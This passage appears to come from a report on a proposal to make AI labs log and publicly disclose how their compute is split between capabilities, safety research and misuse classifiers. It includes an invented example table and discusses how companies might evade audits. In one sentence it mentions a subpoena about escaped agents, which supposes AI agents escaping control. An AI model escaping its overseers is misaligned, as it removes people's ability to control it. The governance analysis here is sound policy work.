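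The log would record how long a job ran, on which chips, for whom and with what data. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort jobs into categories and convert the use of different chips into a common unit. An outside auditor would check the result. The conversion would have been useful in the Superalignment dispute, because 2% of a company's chips is much less than 2% of its computing power if the chips are its oldest.

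Dean and Larsen illustrate the published totals with invented numbers, first for a lab working as usual and then for one that has agreed to slow down.

| Use of compute (invented example) | As usual | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
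| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first column, non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. The classifiers use as much compute as that research does. In this example, they add about 19% to the compute needed to serve customers, which is close to what Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added. At the 1% overhead of the 2026 version, they would need only about 0.2% of the lab's compute, and the compute saved would be almost enough to double non-capabilities research.

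Publishing these categories regularly would test the crowding-out account directly. When OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, a series of such reports would have shown whether safety research or capabilities research shrank in the same weeks. Each monitoring job would also carry a link to the work it monitors, so an auditor could calculate the overhead without relying on the company's estimate. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. The descriptions would show whether the category consisted of alignment research, security tests or something else. Westover and Sheffield's proposed definition of the category would include some narrow product development.

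Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could cheat by mislabeling the jobs auditors see or by running jobs on chips the auditors don't know about. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial filings, so that lying would have legal consequences. They concede that a determined cheat could get around their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole research category in their example.

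Larsen and Dean write on their group's blog that they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year. The logs would be useful even without the cap, and they would be more accurate, because a company that faces no limit has less reason to disguise its work.

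They would still miss researchers' time, which may be what safety research needs most. If an alignment researcher spends two weeks helping lawyers answer a subpoena about escaped agents, her experiments might keep running, and the log would show no change.
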